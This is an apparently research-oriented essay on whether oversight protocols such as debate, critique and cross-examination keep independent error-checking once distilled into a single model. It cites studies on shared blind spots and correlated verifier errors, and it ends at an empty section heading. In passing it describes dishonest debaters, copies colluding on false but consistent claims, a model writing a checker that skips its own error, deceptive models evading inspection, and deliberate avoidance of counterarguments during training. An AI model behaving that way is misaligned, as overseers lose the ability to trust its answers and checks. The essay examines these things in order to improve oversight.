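# Does checking stay independent when an oversight protocol is distilled into one model?

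## Debate, critique and cross-examination, and how they end up in one model

Debate, critique and cross-examination use a second participant to look for an AI system's mistakes. They come from scalable oversight, a branch of AI safety research on how people, or weaker AI models, can supervise a system whose work they could not check unaided. The participants are usually large language models, often copies of the same one. Developers can also train a single model to do the work of all the participants, which is cheaper to run, but it is unclear whether that model still catches the mistakes. Nobody seems to have published the direct test, which would run a protocol with separate models, train one model on the results, and count the errors each arrangement catches. The evidence so far consists of partial comparisons.

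Suppose a model has written a forty-step proof of a theorem about every positive whole number n. Step 14 divides both sides of an equation by n − 3. When n is 3, this divides by zero, and nothing else in the proof covers that case, so the proof is invalid. A mathematician reading all forty steps might miss the error. A second model, instructed only to find a flaw, reports that step 14 fails for n = 3. The mathematician can then check that one step by substituting 3 for n.

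The model that wrote the proof is the maker, the model looking for flaws is the checker, and the mathematician who hears both and decides is the judge. This arrangement depends on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of annotated errors for this kind of research, presents a similar idea as the key hypothesis behind debate: in many domains, it may be easier to spot what is wrong with a false statement than to verify a true one directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a long research plan from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to approve it, but they can quickly judge a complaint about a few lines. Similarly, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), language models that fail to locate an error in a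 piece of reasoning can often correct it once told where it is.

### The three protocols

In critique, the simplest of these protocols, the maker gives a finished answer, the checker writes down what is wrong with it, and the judge reads both. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two early cases. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained a model on critiques written by people, and its critiques helped both humans and other models find problems in summaries. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained critics to catch bugs in model-written code, and human raters using these critics caught more bugs than raters working alone.

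Some systems split the checker's job between two agents. In OSVerify, a proof-checking system described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, one agent goes through a solution piece by piece and flags possible errors. The other judges each flagged error separately, as not real, minor or substantial. This copies how a human referee first suspects a step and then works out whether the suspicion is fair.

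A critique can itself be wrong, of course, and the judge may not be able to tell. Debate deals with this by letting the maker answer back. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set it up as a game:

1. Two debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge, a human, reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
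5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to maximise its own chance of winning.

Debate then depends on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. To argue that a short exchange might be enough, they imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. One debater says that a particular lemma is the first mistake. The other replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they keep narrowing the disagreement until it comes down to one inference that the judge can follow. By naming the first mistake, the challenger has accepted everything before it, and so can't keep retreating to earlier complaints.

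To put this mathematically, let H be a quick check that the judge can carry out on a question q. A judge working alone can only compute H(q). If a maker supplies a supporting argument x, the judge can settle any question where ∃x H(q, x) holds, meaning that some argument x passes the check. Adding one reply y from an opponent gives ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that there is an argument the judge accepts whatever the opponent replies. As the number of turns grows, debate with perfect play reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. It assumes debaters with unlimited ability, which no trained model has.

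Cross-examination fixes a weakness in debate that lets a dishonest debater change its story to suit each attack. Suppose step 9 of the broken proof contains "for n large enough". If the checker attacks step 14, the maker can reply that "large enough" means greater than 3, so the division is fine. If the checker instead objects that the theorem should cover every positive n, the maker can reply that every positive n is large enough. Either reply might satisfy a judge. They can't both be true, but a debate that follows a single line of argument brings out only one of them.

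The remedy comes from Barnes and Christiano. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes it, a debater may at any point erase the opponent's memory of the current debate and ask it to commit to whether some statement is true. This is easy with language models, because the debater can question a fresh copy. The copy has the proof but has not seen the argument, so it cannot tell which reading of "large enough" would be convenient. Its answer goes back into the main debate, where a debater loses points for contradicting it. In the mathematical analogy, this extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP. The remedy does not help with obfuscated arguments, in which a maker breaks a claim into many sub-claims, one of them is false, and neither side can tell which.

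A small experiment in the 2018 paper suggests how much it helps to make a dishonest debater commit to its answer in advance. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six visible pixels, and it was 59.4% accurate when the pixels were chosen at random. Irving and colleagues then had two players, one honest and one lying, take turns choosing the pixels. The honest player won 74.4% of games when the liar could change its false label during the game, and 88.9% when the liar had to name the label beforehand. A search program chose the pixels and no language was involved, so the result illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how well models argue.

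### Two things that go by the name of debate

A lot of research uses "debate" to mean a cooperative process in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own, and then vote or settle on a consensus. There need not be a judge, and no copy wins by exposing a fault. In a typical set-up, from *MAD-OPD* (2026), two models first answer without seeing each other's work. In the second round, each receives both answers and revises its own, under a prompt that includes the words "You don't have to agree".

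Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, list both purposes, better performance and safety, under the single heading of multi-agent debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, distinguish the two and study whether a weaker judge can supervise stronger debaters. They also cite Huang and colleagues (2023), who found that debate used to improve answers on reasoning tasks did no better than a majority vote over the same number of responses.

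The distinction matters for distillation because a model can learn to revise its answers after seeing other answers without learning to look for a flaw that someone wants to hide. Some cases fall in between. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses "debate" for a single critique turn with no assigned sides, which is closer to critique than to the 2018 game.

### Who plays the parts

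In practice one model often plays both sides. Irving and colleagues recommended this because a much stronger debater can tell lies that the other can't refute, and using the same network for both keeps them evenly matched. Kenton and colleagues used Gemini Pro 1.5 for both debaters in their main experiments, with judges ranging from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. In mathematics, *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes Aletheia, a research agent that is built on Google's Gemini Deep Think and generates, verifies and corrects proofs.

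More recently, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about ten scientific and technological developments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words. They added a rule that each debater keep to a line of reasoning consistent with its assigned position, because they feared that two copies of a model fine-tuned to be truthful might otherwise drift towards one shared position and express it in different words. So it can take some effort to keep copies of one model arguing different positions, even when the sessions are separate and the sides are fixed.

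How much these debates help is disputed. In that study, human judges were correct 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though that drop could be due to chance. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat direct answering when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see, but the results were otherwise mixed. On some tasks, therefore, a distilled model that loses the benefit of debate may lose little.

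### Three degrees of merging

Merging is attractive mainly because it reduces computation. An explicit protocol runs as separate model calls whose messages a person can read, so every answer takes several calls. If every participant reads every other's output, computation can grow with the square of the number of participants (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *AgentArk*).

Three training methods come up repeatedly. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Distillation trains one model on the outputs or judgements of another system, here a whole protocol, so that the model can do that system's job alone.

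The mildest form of merging is to share weights but keep the sessions separate. The maker and checker are the same network, but each starts with an empty conversation, and the developer chooses what goes into it. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof-writing system of this sort. Its verifier receives the original problem and the finished proof, but none of the reasoning or failed attempts that led to the proof.

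A single conversation can even hold all the roles, with the model writing a proof and then checking it a few lines later. The checker then sees everything the maker wrote, which isn't necessarily bad. Irving and colleagues suggested sharing more than text by giving each debater access to the other's activations, the internal values the network computed while producing its earlier statements, so that the pair become "one agent competing against itself". They thought this would make an intentional lie trivial to discover, though not always to refute. They added that training should treat those earlier activations as fixed, since otherwise one side could learn to shape its own internal state to manipulate the other.

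Full merging trains the roles into the weights, so the model then writes out little or no exchange between them. Luo and colleagues had five copies of a model debate cooperatively, and favoured the stretches of reasoning in which a copy started out wrong and reached the right answer after criticism. They then trained other, mostly smaller, models on this material. Training made these models 4.8% more accurate on average, which left them slightly less accurate than the five-copy debate. These accuracy figures don't show how often a distilled model would notice a fault in a proof it was given, or in its own.

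Debates can also be used to train the judge. Wang and colleagues use "debate distillation" to mean fine-tuning a weaker verifier on debate transcripts, together with the correct answers, so that it judges later debates better. A project described as distilling debate may therefore have produced either a better maker or a better judge.

In a sense, the full merger was part of the plan from the beginning. Irving and colleagues say that after training it is enough to stop at step 2, when the debaters state their answers, without running the debate. They hoped that a model trained under threat of refutation would answer honestly with no opponent present, perhaps after simulating the objections internally.

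### An earlier version: iterated amplification

The same hope appears in another 2018 proposal, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). A human H receives a question that is too hard to answer directly, breaks it into subquestions, gives these to copies of a model X, and combines the replies. The human and the copies together are called Amplify^H(X). Training then teaches X to predict this team's final answer from the question alone. The improved X goes back into the team, which gets a little better, and the cycle repeats. At the start X answers at random, so in effect it learns from the human, and only later do the copies contribute much.

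If all goes well, the final model approximates a very large team of people consulting one another, but it does not keep the team's procedure. Christiano and colleagues say that the breakdown into subquestions is discarded and that what the model has learned will generally not mirror it. They considered this a strength because working through a problem piece by piece can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole, though it is a loss for anyone who wanted to read the intermediate steps.

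Their tests used five toy problems, with a short program standing in for the human. One problem was to find where an item ends up after repeating the same shuffle of 64 items k times. The program splits a question about 2k rounds into two questions about k rounds, the second starting from the answer to the first. The model needed about 7,000 calls to the program on this task and at most 24,000 on any of the five, whereas ordinary training from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. So a model trained this way can learn from modest guidance when a problem splits cleanly. The tests don't show whether people can split messy real problems this way, and in October 2025 *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed the technique among those that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

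Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, worried that a model trained by imitation might behave well in training while pursuing some other objective. In one of the proposals, the assisted human also inspects the model. Every time the training target changes, the human, with help from an earlier version of the model, checks the current one for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour, using methods such as tools for reading the network's internals and inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. In a second proposal, the inspection becomes part of the training signal, and the model learns both to imitate the assisted human and to lower that human's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

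Both put a checker back after the merger has removed the team. In the first, the inspector is always at least as strong as the targets the model learned from, but Hubinger notes that the model can outgrow those targets, and that a deceptive model might hide its deception even from a stronger inspector. Another concern is that the inspector's assistant is an ancestor of the model under inspection.

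### What "independent" can mean

That last worry is about independence, which can mean at least three separate properties of a checker. A checker that lacks just one of them can still accept the proof with the bad step 14.

Errors are independent when the checker's failures coincide with the maker's no more often than chance predicts. Suppose a checker overlooks a fifth of all flaws and the maker's proofs contain ten. If the failures are independent, about two flaws will be joint misses, meaning that they get past both the maker and the checker. But suppose the maker and checker share a blind spot, a kind of error that a model systematically makes or accepts, such as dividing without asking whether the divisor can be zero. Then eight of the ten might get through, even though the same checker still catches four in five flaws in other authors' proofs. Neither a new session nor a generous reward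 for finding flaws would help with step 14.

An and colleagues first used one model to write and verify proofs in separate calls, so nothing leaked between them, but the verifier still often missed subtle flaws. Their finished system splits verification into stages, each with its own narrow list of things to check. In one configuration, GPT-5.5 both wrote and verified the proofs. The verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and human experts agreed with all 17. This is encouraging, and it suggests that a checker can still work when it shares weights with the writer, if it has well-defined things to look for. But the sample is small, and if one in ten accepted proofs were actually wrong, 17 correct ones in a row would still occur about one time in six.

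Independence of information means that the checker has not seen the maker's reasoning or another checker's verdict. Suppose a different model would have caught the error in step 14 on a cold reading, but it receives the maker's working notes along with the proof. The maker wrote in those notes that small cases are routine, so the checker takes this on trust and moves on. An and colleagues found that a single session that both wrote and verified a proof was predisposed to accept its own arguments even when they contained errors, a problem they named context contamination. Using separate sessions fixes this problem only. Cross-examination relies on the same kind of separation, since the fresh copy's usefulness comes from what it hasn't read.

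A checker has independent incentives when its reward depends on being right about faults, regardless of what the maker gains or loses. A checker that has its own strengths, sees only the proof, and is able to spot the division by zero can still learn to pass the proof if its reward goes up whenever the judge accepts one. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but rejected the idea because nobody can define honesty in advance, so the two could collude on statements that are consistent with each other but false.

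Their own zero-sum rule prevents that kind of collusion, but it doesn't quite meet the definition either. Because the opponent gains whenever the maker loses, it gains as much from inventing a fault as from finding a real one, provided the judge believes it.

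## Three answers to whether the checking survives

People can disagree about which kind of independence the checking depends on, and so about what is lost when the protocol is distilled into one model. The simulation argument is that little is lost, because copies of one network were never very separate. The blind-spot argument is that a checker with the maker's weights shares the maker's blind spots, so real checking needs a different model. The reward argument is that the weights matter less than the reward, and that a copy can check well if training rewards it for finding faults.

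Nobody seems to have defended any of the three answers in print as a claim about distillation. The strongest case for each extends results about prompting, software testing or safety training beyond the original papers' conclusions.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, call for independence of both information and incentives when coding agents check each other's software. They also require that the builder's program be unable to start, configure or shut down the verifier, a rule adapted from an engineering standard for human teams. A single merged model loses most of this independence, so it matters which parts a developer can do without.

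### The roles were one network already

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) observes that most systems that look like teams of AI agents are one model given several sets of instructions. It proves that, under certain conditions, the model can play all the parts in turn in one running conversation.

An agent in this proof consists of a base model b, a system prompt p (its standing instructions) and some tools. A workflow is a set of agents with rules that determine, from the history h so far, which agent i acts next. That agent's message is sampled from b(· | p_i, h), the model's probability distribution over replies given the agent's instructions and the history. The message and any tool results then join the history.

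The simulator is a single conversation with b. At every step it puts in the instructions for the role whose turn it is, shows the same visible history, and samples a reply. Proposition 1 states that the workflow and the simulator produce transcripts with the same probability distribution if three conditions hold:

1. Tools have deterministic effects, so the same input always gives the same result.
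2. The rules for who acts next depend only on the visible history and the tool outputs.
3. The model picks its words by a deterministic rule, such as always taking the likeliest, or else both set-ups use the same random draws.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. At the start both histories contain only the task. Suppose the two distributions over histories match up to some step. Given any particular history, condition 2 makes both set-ups choose the same role, so both put the same instructions and the same text to the same model, and they get the same distribution over replies. Condition 1 gives them the same tool results. The histories therefore still match one step later, and so on to the end. (Condition 3 is stronger than the result needs. Ordinary random sampling would also give equal distributions, and sharing the random draws makes the individual transcripts identical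 too.)

The proof is short because a language model in such a system has no memory beyond the text it is given. A "different agent" with the same weights, instructions and history does not differ in any way that affects its output. So if a checker reads everything the maker wrote and runs on the same network, a developer gains nothing by calling it a second agent. Asking the same model in the same conversation to find a flaw in the forty-step proof would be equally effective.

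The experiments mostly used GPT-4o mini. The workflows came from two automatic design programs, the older AFlow and OneFlow, which the paper introduces. OneFlow searches for workflows with fewer agents and longer instructions. Each workflow was run both as separate calls and as a single conversation. The scores are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | AFlow, separate calls | AFlow, one conversation | OneFlow, separate calls | OneFlow, one conversation |
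|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (question answering) | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (question answering) | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

According to the paper, one conversation matches or slightly exceeds the separate agents. That is a fair summary for OneFlow, which never did worse in one conversation. AFlow's workflows scored lower on four of the six benchmarks, and the 3.7-point drop on HotpotQA is far larger than the variation between runs. With a small open model, Qwen-3 8B, an AFlow workflow gained 3.7 points on HumanEval, rising from 86.8% to 90.5%. If the proposition described these runs exactly, gaps this large should not appear.

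The gains probably appear because the single conversation keeps all the earlier text. In the Qwen runs, the average input grew from 2,302 to 3,269 tokens (word fragments) for AFlow and from 920 to 1,288 for OneFlow, so later roles read material the separate agents never saw. The paper attributes OneFlow's small gains to this extra context.

Extra context can make a checker useless, even though it may help a maker. Step 9 of the broken proof contains the phrase "for n large enough". A judge suspects that the phrase has no fixed meaning and separately asks two fresh copies of the maker what it means. If each copy answers "greater than 3" half the time and "every positive n" the other half, the two copies contradict each other in half of all trials, which exposes the fault.

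If both questions are asked in one running conversation, the first reply comes out as before, but the model produces the second with the first in its context. If it repeats the first reply nine times in ten, the contradiction shows up in one trial in ten. Each reply taken alone is as likely as before, but the probability of the pair has changed. With q for the question and a₁ and a₂ for the replies, the pair has probability b(a₁ | q) × b(a₂ | q) when the replies come from separate copies, and b(a₁ | q) × b(a₂ | q, a₁) when they come from one conversation. These are equal only if the first reply doesn't affect the second.

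All three numbered conditions hold in this example. What fails is the set-up's assumption that the simulator shows each role the same visible history as the workflow would. The formal model gives every agent the full history, so it can't represent protocols such as cross-examination, in which one copy must not read another's answer.

A developer could restore the match by hiding the first reply before asking the second question, but this would also remove the saving. A single conversation costs less because the model can reuse stored calculations for text it has already read (the "KV cache"), and by the paper's formula, this saves nothing when the roles' contexts don't overlap. Running AFlow's HotpotQA workflow in a single conversation cut its estimated cost from $1.44 to $0.53, but HotpotQA is also where accuracy fell most.

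The paper limits its claim to collaborative tasks and to agents that share one base model. Its benchmarks score final answers, not how many faults a checker caught. The proposition also covers prompting, with the weights of b unchanged. Distillation replaces b with a new model and drops most of the messages, which leaves no matching sequence of calls for the induction. The paper mentions training one agent to carry out whole workflows only as future work.

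Getting from there to "little is lost in distillation" takes a further argument, and the best material for one comes from Irving and colleagues. They point out that machine learning often uses a helper in training and then discards it. For example, some reinforcement learning methods train a second network to estimate how well the first is doing, and need only the first afterwards. Irving and colleagues also thought that attacking one's own position is a good way to think, so a strong enough model might learn to do it internally even if nobody trained it to. The accuracy that AgentArk's distilled debaters retained is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that they attack their own answers.

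### A copy shares the maker's blind spots

A sceptic can object that if two copies of a model are interchangeable, the second should make the same mistakes as the first. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on automatic checks of coding agents' work, describes a model that leaves a case out of a program and then writes a checker that doesn't look for that case, so the faulty program passes.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives this worry a mathematical form, borrowed from older research on software reliability. For a situation x, such as a step in a proof, let b(x) be the probability that the maker introduces an error and t(x) the probability that the checker misses it. Even if the two fail separately once x is fixed, the share of situations in which an error gets past both is

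P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t),

where E is the average over situations. The covariance term, Cov(b, t), is positive when the situations that trip the maker also tend to trip the checker.

Suppose a fifth of all steps are awkward, because they hide a special case like n = 3, and the rest are routine. On routine steps the maker errs 5% of the time and the checker misses 10% of errors. On awkward steps the maker errs 30% of the time and the checker misses 60% of errors. Averaged over all steps, the maker's error rate is 10% and the checker's miss rate is 20%. If their mistakes were independent, errors would escape on 2% of steps. The actual rate is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 4%, twice as high.

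Failures can be correlated even without shared weights. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs written independently by people failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem argues that two copies of a model should share even more failures, because the same patterns are also normal for both. For example, if the model often writes code that divides without checking for a zero divisor, a copy reviewing that code is unlikely to flag the division.

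Repeating the check doesn't solve this. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives each error its own probability α that the verifier accepts it. The chance that k checks all accept an error is the average of α^k across errors. If nine errors in ten have α = 0.2 and the verifier always misses the tenth (α = 1), one check lets through 28% of errors and three checks let through 10.7%. More checks barely help after that, because the 10% with α = 1 always pass. Three independent checks with the same 28% miss rate would let through about 2%.

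Some direct evidence comes from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which six open models answered questions about medical images and then each judged the wrong answers of all six. Each judgement took place in a fresh session, with no indication of which model had written the answer. After adjusting for lenient judges and for errors that fool everyone, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, since it made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time.

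That is a serious result for anyone who hopes a fresh session is enough. But it comes from fairly small models on a task that suits the blind-spot argument. Checking what a scan shows often means looking at the scan again, whereas checking a division by n − 3 takes only one substitution.

The same study also suggests that a model can catch some of its own errors. When a fresh attempt disagreed with the accepted answer, the researchers turned the disagreement into a narrow question about the image. A new session of the same model answered it without seeing either candidate answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also withdrew 12.1% of the right ones. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists similar reasons why a checker with the same weights as the maker can still be useful. Disagreements between several attempts at a problem may show where to look, a finished answer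 lets the checker concentrate on one claim, and a targeted search or recalculation can bring in evidence that the maker never used. Errors can still be missed when nobody examines the claim or the available evidence can't settle it.

A stronger claim is that checking needs another model. Sion and April compared a verifier in a fresh context with one from another provider, using three software services with 46 planted faults. The fresh-context verifier caught more of the faults than the builder's own tests did, and using a verifier from another provider did not improve detection. This is good evidence that a builder's tests are incomplete and that a fresh session helps with that. It is little evidence against the blind-spot argument, which is about errors the maker itself tends to make. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* therefore requires blind spots to be measured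 on the generator's own errors. In Sion and April's experiment, the builder's programs were correct and the researchers had planted the faults, so the results don't tell us much about whether a fresh session would have noticed a mistake that the builder was prone to make.

There is also a reply in principle, which is that a separate model may not be very independent. Developers train on overlapping public text, build on common base models, and tune against the same tests. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which all made broadly the same coding errors. Switching vendors therefore guarantees little, and studies of correlated errors tend to find that mixing models helps but leaves their errors far from independent. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* includes a small trial in which a team of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 85.5 on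 DROP, against 87.5 for the best workflow that used Haiku alone. The workflow came from an automatic search that nobody had tuned for mixed teams, so this is weak evidence, but it shows that adding a second model doesn't always improve results.

Ghanem allows for checkers other than language models, because static analysers and proof checkers also escape the shared blind spots for the kinds of error they cover. A proof assistant, which checks formal proofs step by step, would reject the maker's cancellation of n − 3 without a proof that it isn't zero, whether or not language models usually accept that step. But it could not check whether the theorem was the one the mathematician wanted. Ghanem's central claim is that models fail together when they build, defend and test software. Ghanem labels this a hypothesis, which nobody has measured across all three roles.

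According to the blind-spot argument, the errors of two copies of one model were never independent, so distilling a protocol that used them destroys little independence. The simulation argument also implies that little is lost, but the blind-spot argument implies that the original protocol was much weaker. Distillation should do the most damage when the protocol used two different models and the developer distils both into one. The student might learn to catch what the checking model caught, or it might end up with a single set of blind spots where there used to be two.

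### What matters is what the checker is rewarded for

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes a version of debate in which two copies of a model are trained to point out each other's flaws to a human judge. The paper doesn't present this proposal as a reply to the blind-spot argument, but the proposal suggests one.

A blind spot may be partly a habit, and training can change habits. Ordinary training doesn't specifically reward a model for checking whether n − 3 could be zero. If the checker is rewarded for every fault that the judge confirms, it should learn to try small values of n. The maker loses each time this works, so it should learn to treat n = 3 separately. The two roles can start with identical weights and still end up missing fewer faults together than they did at first. On this view, measuring how often copies of an untrained model fail together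 can't show that a trained checker will be just as blind.

A verifier with the wrong reward isn't independent, however separate the models are. Sion and April observe that a verifier rewarded when the software ships has the same incentive as the builder. They also forbid their verifier to repair what it finds, because that would make it a second builder. A merged model that writes, checks and corrects its own proof has the same problem.

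A subtler difficulty is that a reward can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. If neither role ever tries n = 3, the checker is never rewarded for trying it, and no amount of training will remove the blind spot. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worry about a deliberate version, in which a model avoids a good counterargument so that training won't reinforce it. They want "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the models are not leaving high-reward strategies untried. One of their suggestions is to freeze the maker, keep training the checker against it, and see whether the maker starts to lose. They say that nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees of this kind.

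Suppose, though, that training goes well, and the developer then switches off the reward and deploys the maker alone. The maker has learned to give answers that survived attack during training, which is useful, but nobody is attacking its answers now. Whether a proof gets checked at all depends on the same network that wrote it. If the developer deploys the checker alone instead, it can still examine other people's work. But it was trained against one particular maker, so it may do less well on errors that this maker never made.

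Irving and colleagues expected that debates could stop at the answers once training was over, but they also describe how the skill of pointing out flaws might fade during training. Both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws. Then, with few lies left to expose, they lose the skill of exposing them, and one debater goes back to lying and wins for a while. This is a cycle during training, because the other debater has a chance to relearn the skill. A maker deployed alone has no opponent that could relearn it.

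Irving's later papers keep the opposing debater. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) still run the protocol after training, without human feedback, and trust the maker's output only if the other debater points out no flaw. Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, expect that even well-trained debaters may stop playing their best strategies in deployment, either because the questions change or because a model was only pretending to share its trainers' aims. They would therefore subject every answer and action to debate during deployment and regularly retrain the models on the results. For a finished research paper, they would train a separate "checker" version of the model, hold n debates about the paper, and use the paper only if it passes all of them. Even then, they restrict the argument to settings where a few mistakes do little harm.

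This goes well beyond stopping at the answers. It also takes a lot of compute, and saving compute was the main reason to merge the roles. Like any repeated check, the n debates help when the checker misses a fault by chance, but not when it accepts the fault every time.

For a fully distilled model, then, the reward argument applies more to training than to deployment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that safety arguments based on incentives face a general difficulty, because it is unclear how to show that training covered the situations the system will meet later. A maker that learned to look for special cases in number theory may not look for them in geometry. Some developers try to build the incentive into one network. DeepSeekMath-V2, for example, is rewarded both for its proofs and for judging them accurately, but those rewards also end when training does.

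### The facts they disagree about

Much of the dispute comes down to questions that experiments could answer:

- **How often do two copies of one model fail on the same items before any merger?** The blind-spot argument needs the overlap to be large. If it is small, separate copies were providing real independence, and the simulation argument has to explain why a merger wouldn't lose it.
- **Does a model miss more of its own errors than of equally difficult errors by others?** The test has to use a fresh session and hide the author, or it can't separate a blind spot from the effect of having read the maker's reasoning.
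- **What does a model learn from transcripts of debate and critique?** The simulation argument, stretched to cover distillation, needs it to learn to look for faults. It might only learn which answers the debates usually reached.
- **Can a reward for confirmed faults remove a blind spot that both roles started with?** The reward argument depends on this. The blind-spot argument predicts that the checker will mostly get better at finding the kinds of fault it could already find.
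- **Do maker and checker go on disagreeing when training updates one set of weights for both?** If they drift towards accepting the same things, a good reward at the start may not be enough.
- **Does fault-finding last once the opponent and the reward are gone?** Irving's 2018 proposal assumes that enough of the benefit does. The later papers plan for the possibility that it doesn't.
- **Does a different model catch errors that a fresh session of the maker's own model misses?** A large difference on the maker's own errors would favour the blind-spot argument. A small one could mean that the copy was already a good checker, or that the two models had learned the same mistakes from the same data.

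## How independent copies of one model are before any distillation

Distillation can only destroy independence that the original protocol had, so little is lost by merging two copies of a model that already fail on nearly the same items. Developers have three simple ways to make copies differ: sample the model again, give each copy different instructions, or let the copies exchange arguments and revise. Researchers have measured all three, but mostly with copies that answer the same question or judge the same claim, which is similar to having one copy check another's work but not the same.

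### Two measures of overlap

Suppose a maker and a checker each fail on a share p of items, and r is the correlation between their failures. When r is 0, a failure by the maker makes a failure by the checker no more likely. When r is 1, they always fail together. The chance that both fail on an item is

P(both fail) = p² + r·p(1 − p).

If the maker and the checker have the same failure rate p, and their failures have correlation r, both fail on a share p² + rp(1 − p) of items. The p² is what chance alone would produce, and rp(1 − p) is the covariance term in Ghanem's formula. The checker therefore gets right a share (1 − p)(1 − r) of the items that the maker gets wrong, which is a convenient way to interpret a correlation.

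For N roles with the same correlation between every pair, the effective number of votes is

N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) takes its formula for the effective number of votes from survey sampling, where it corrects for interviewing people who resemble one another. The average of N independent votes has 1/N of the variance of a single vote. A correlation of r between votes multiplies that variance by 1 + (N − 1)r, so N correlated votes are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. This number approaches 1/r as N grows. At r = 0.5, a thousand copies are equivalent to slightly fewer than two independent votes.

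The table assumes that every role fails on 20% of items. Ji (2026) measured the correlations of 0.516 and 0.858 in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, for pairs of sessions of one model with different instructions.

| Correlation r | Both fail | Share of the maker's failures that the checker gets right | Effective votes from three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 3.0 |
| 0.516 | 12% | 39% | 1.5 |
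| 0.858 | 18% | 11% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 1.0 |

Even a small correlation lets more errors escape. In the earlier example of routine and awkward proof steps, a correlation of only about 0.17 doubled the rate of escaping errors from 2% to 4%.

These figures count every failure, including a checker's rejection of a sound proof, but only accepting a bad proof can produce a joint miss. They also include items that are hard for all models, so they overstate how much correlation is specific to copies. In Kohli's tests, even nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39. Effective votes apply to checkers that vote, but a checker that shows a specific error, such as step 14 failing for n = 3, can refute a proof without a majority.

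### Sampling the same model again

A language model picks its words partly at random, so a second run may avoid a mistake that the first one made. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this for models acting as judges. They gave seven open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, reasoning problems, each with a reference answer and a candidate answer. Each model decided in ten separate runs whether the two answers agreed.

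The runs mostly repeated one another. On the half of the benchmark where right and wrong candidates were equally common, the correlation between repeated ratings of an item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and the prompt. Ten ratings were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, and by the same calculation, any number of ratings would be worth at most two. The task is narrow, and comparing an answer with a known solution is easier than searching a proof for a flaw. But if a judge's ratings vary this little on an easy comparison, there is little reason to expect them to vary more on a hard one.

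Sampling can help much more when the model has to produce an answer. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared single answers from the small model Qwen2.5-7B with a majority vote over five. Voting raised accuracy from 81.4% to 99.0% on arithmetic, but only from 78.7% to 79.4% on professional medicine questions. The average gain over seven benchmarks was about five points. Presumably a long calculation goes wrong in a different place each time, while a gap in medical knowledge affects every run.

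So sampling again gives real independence against slips but, like any repeated check, very little against blind spots.

### Giving the copies different instructions

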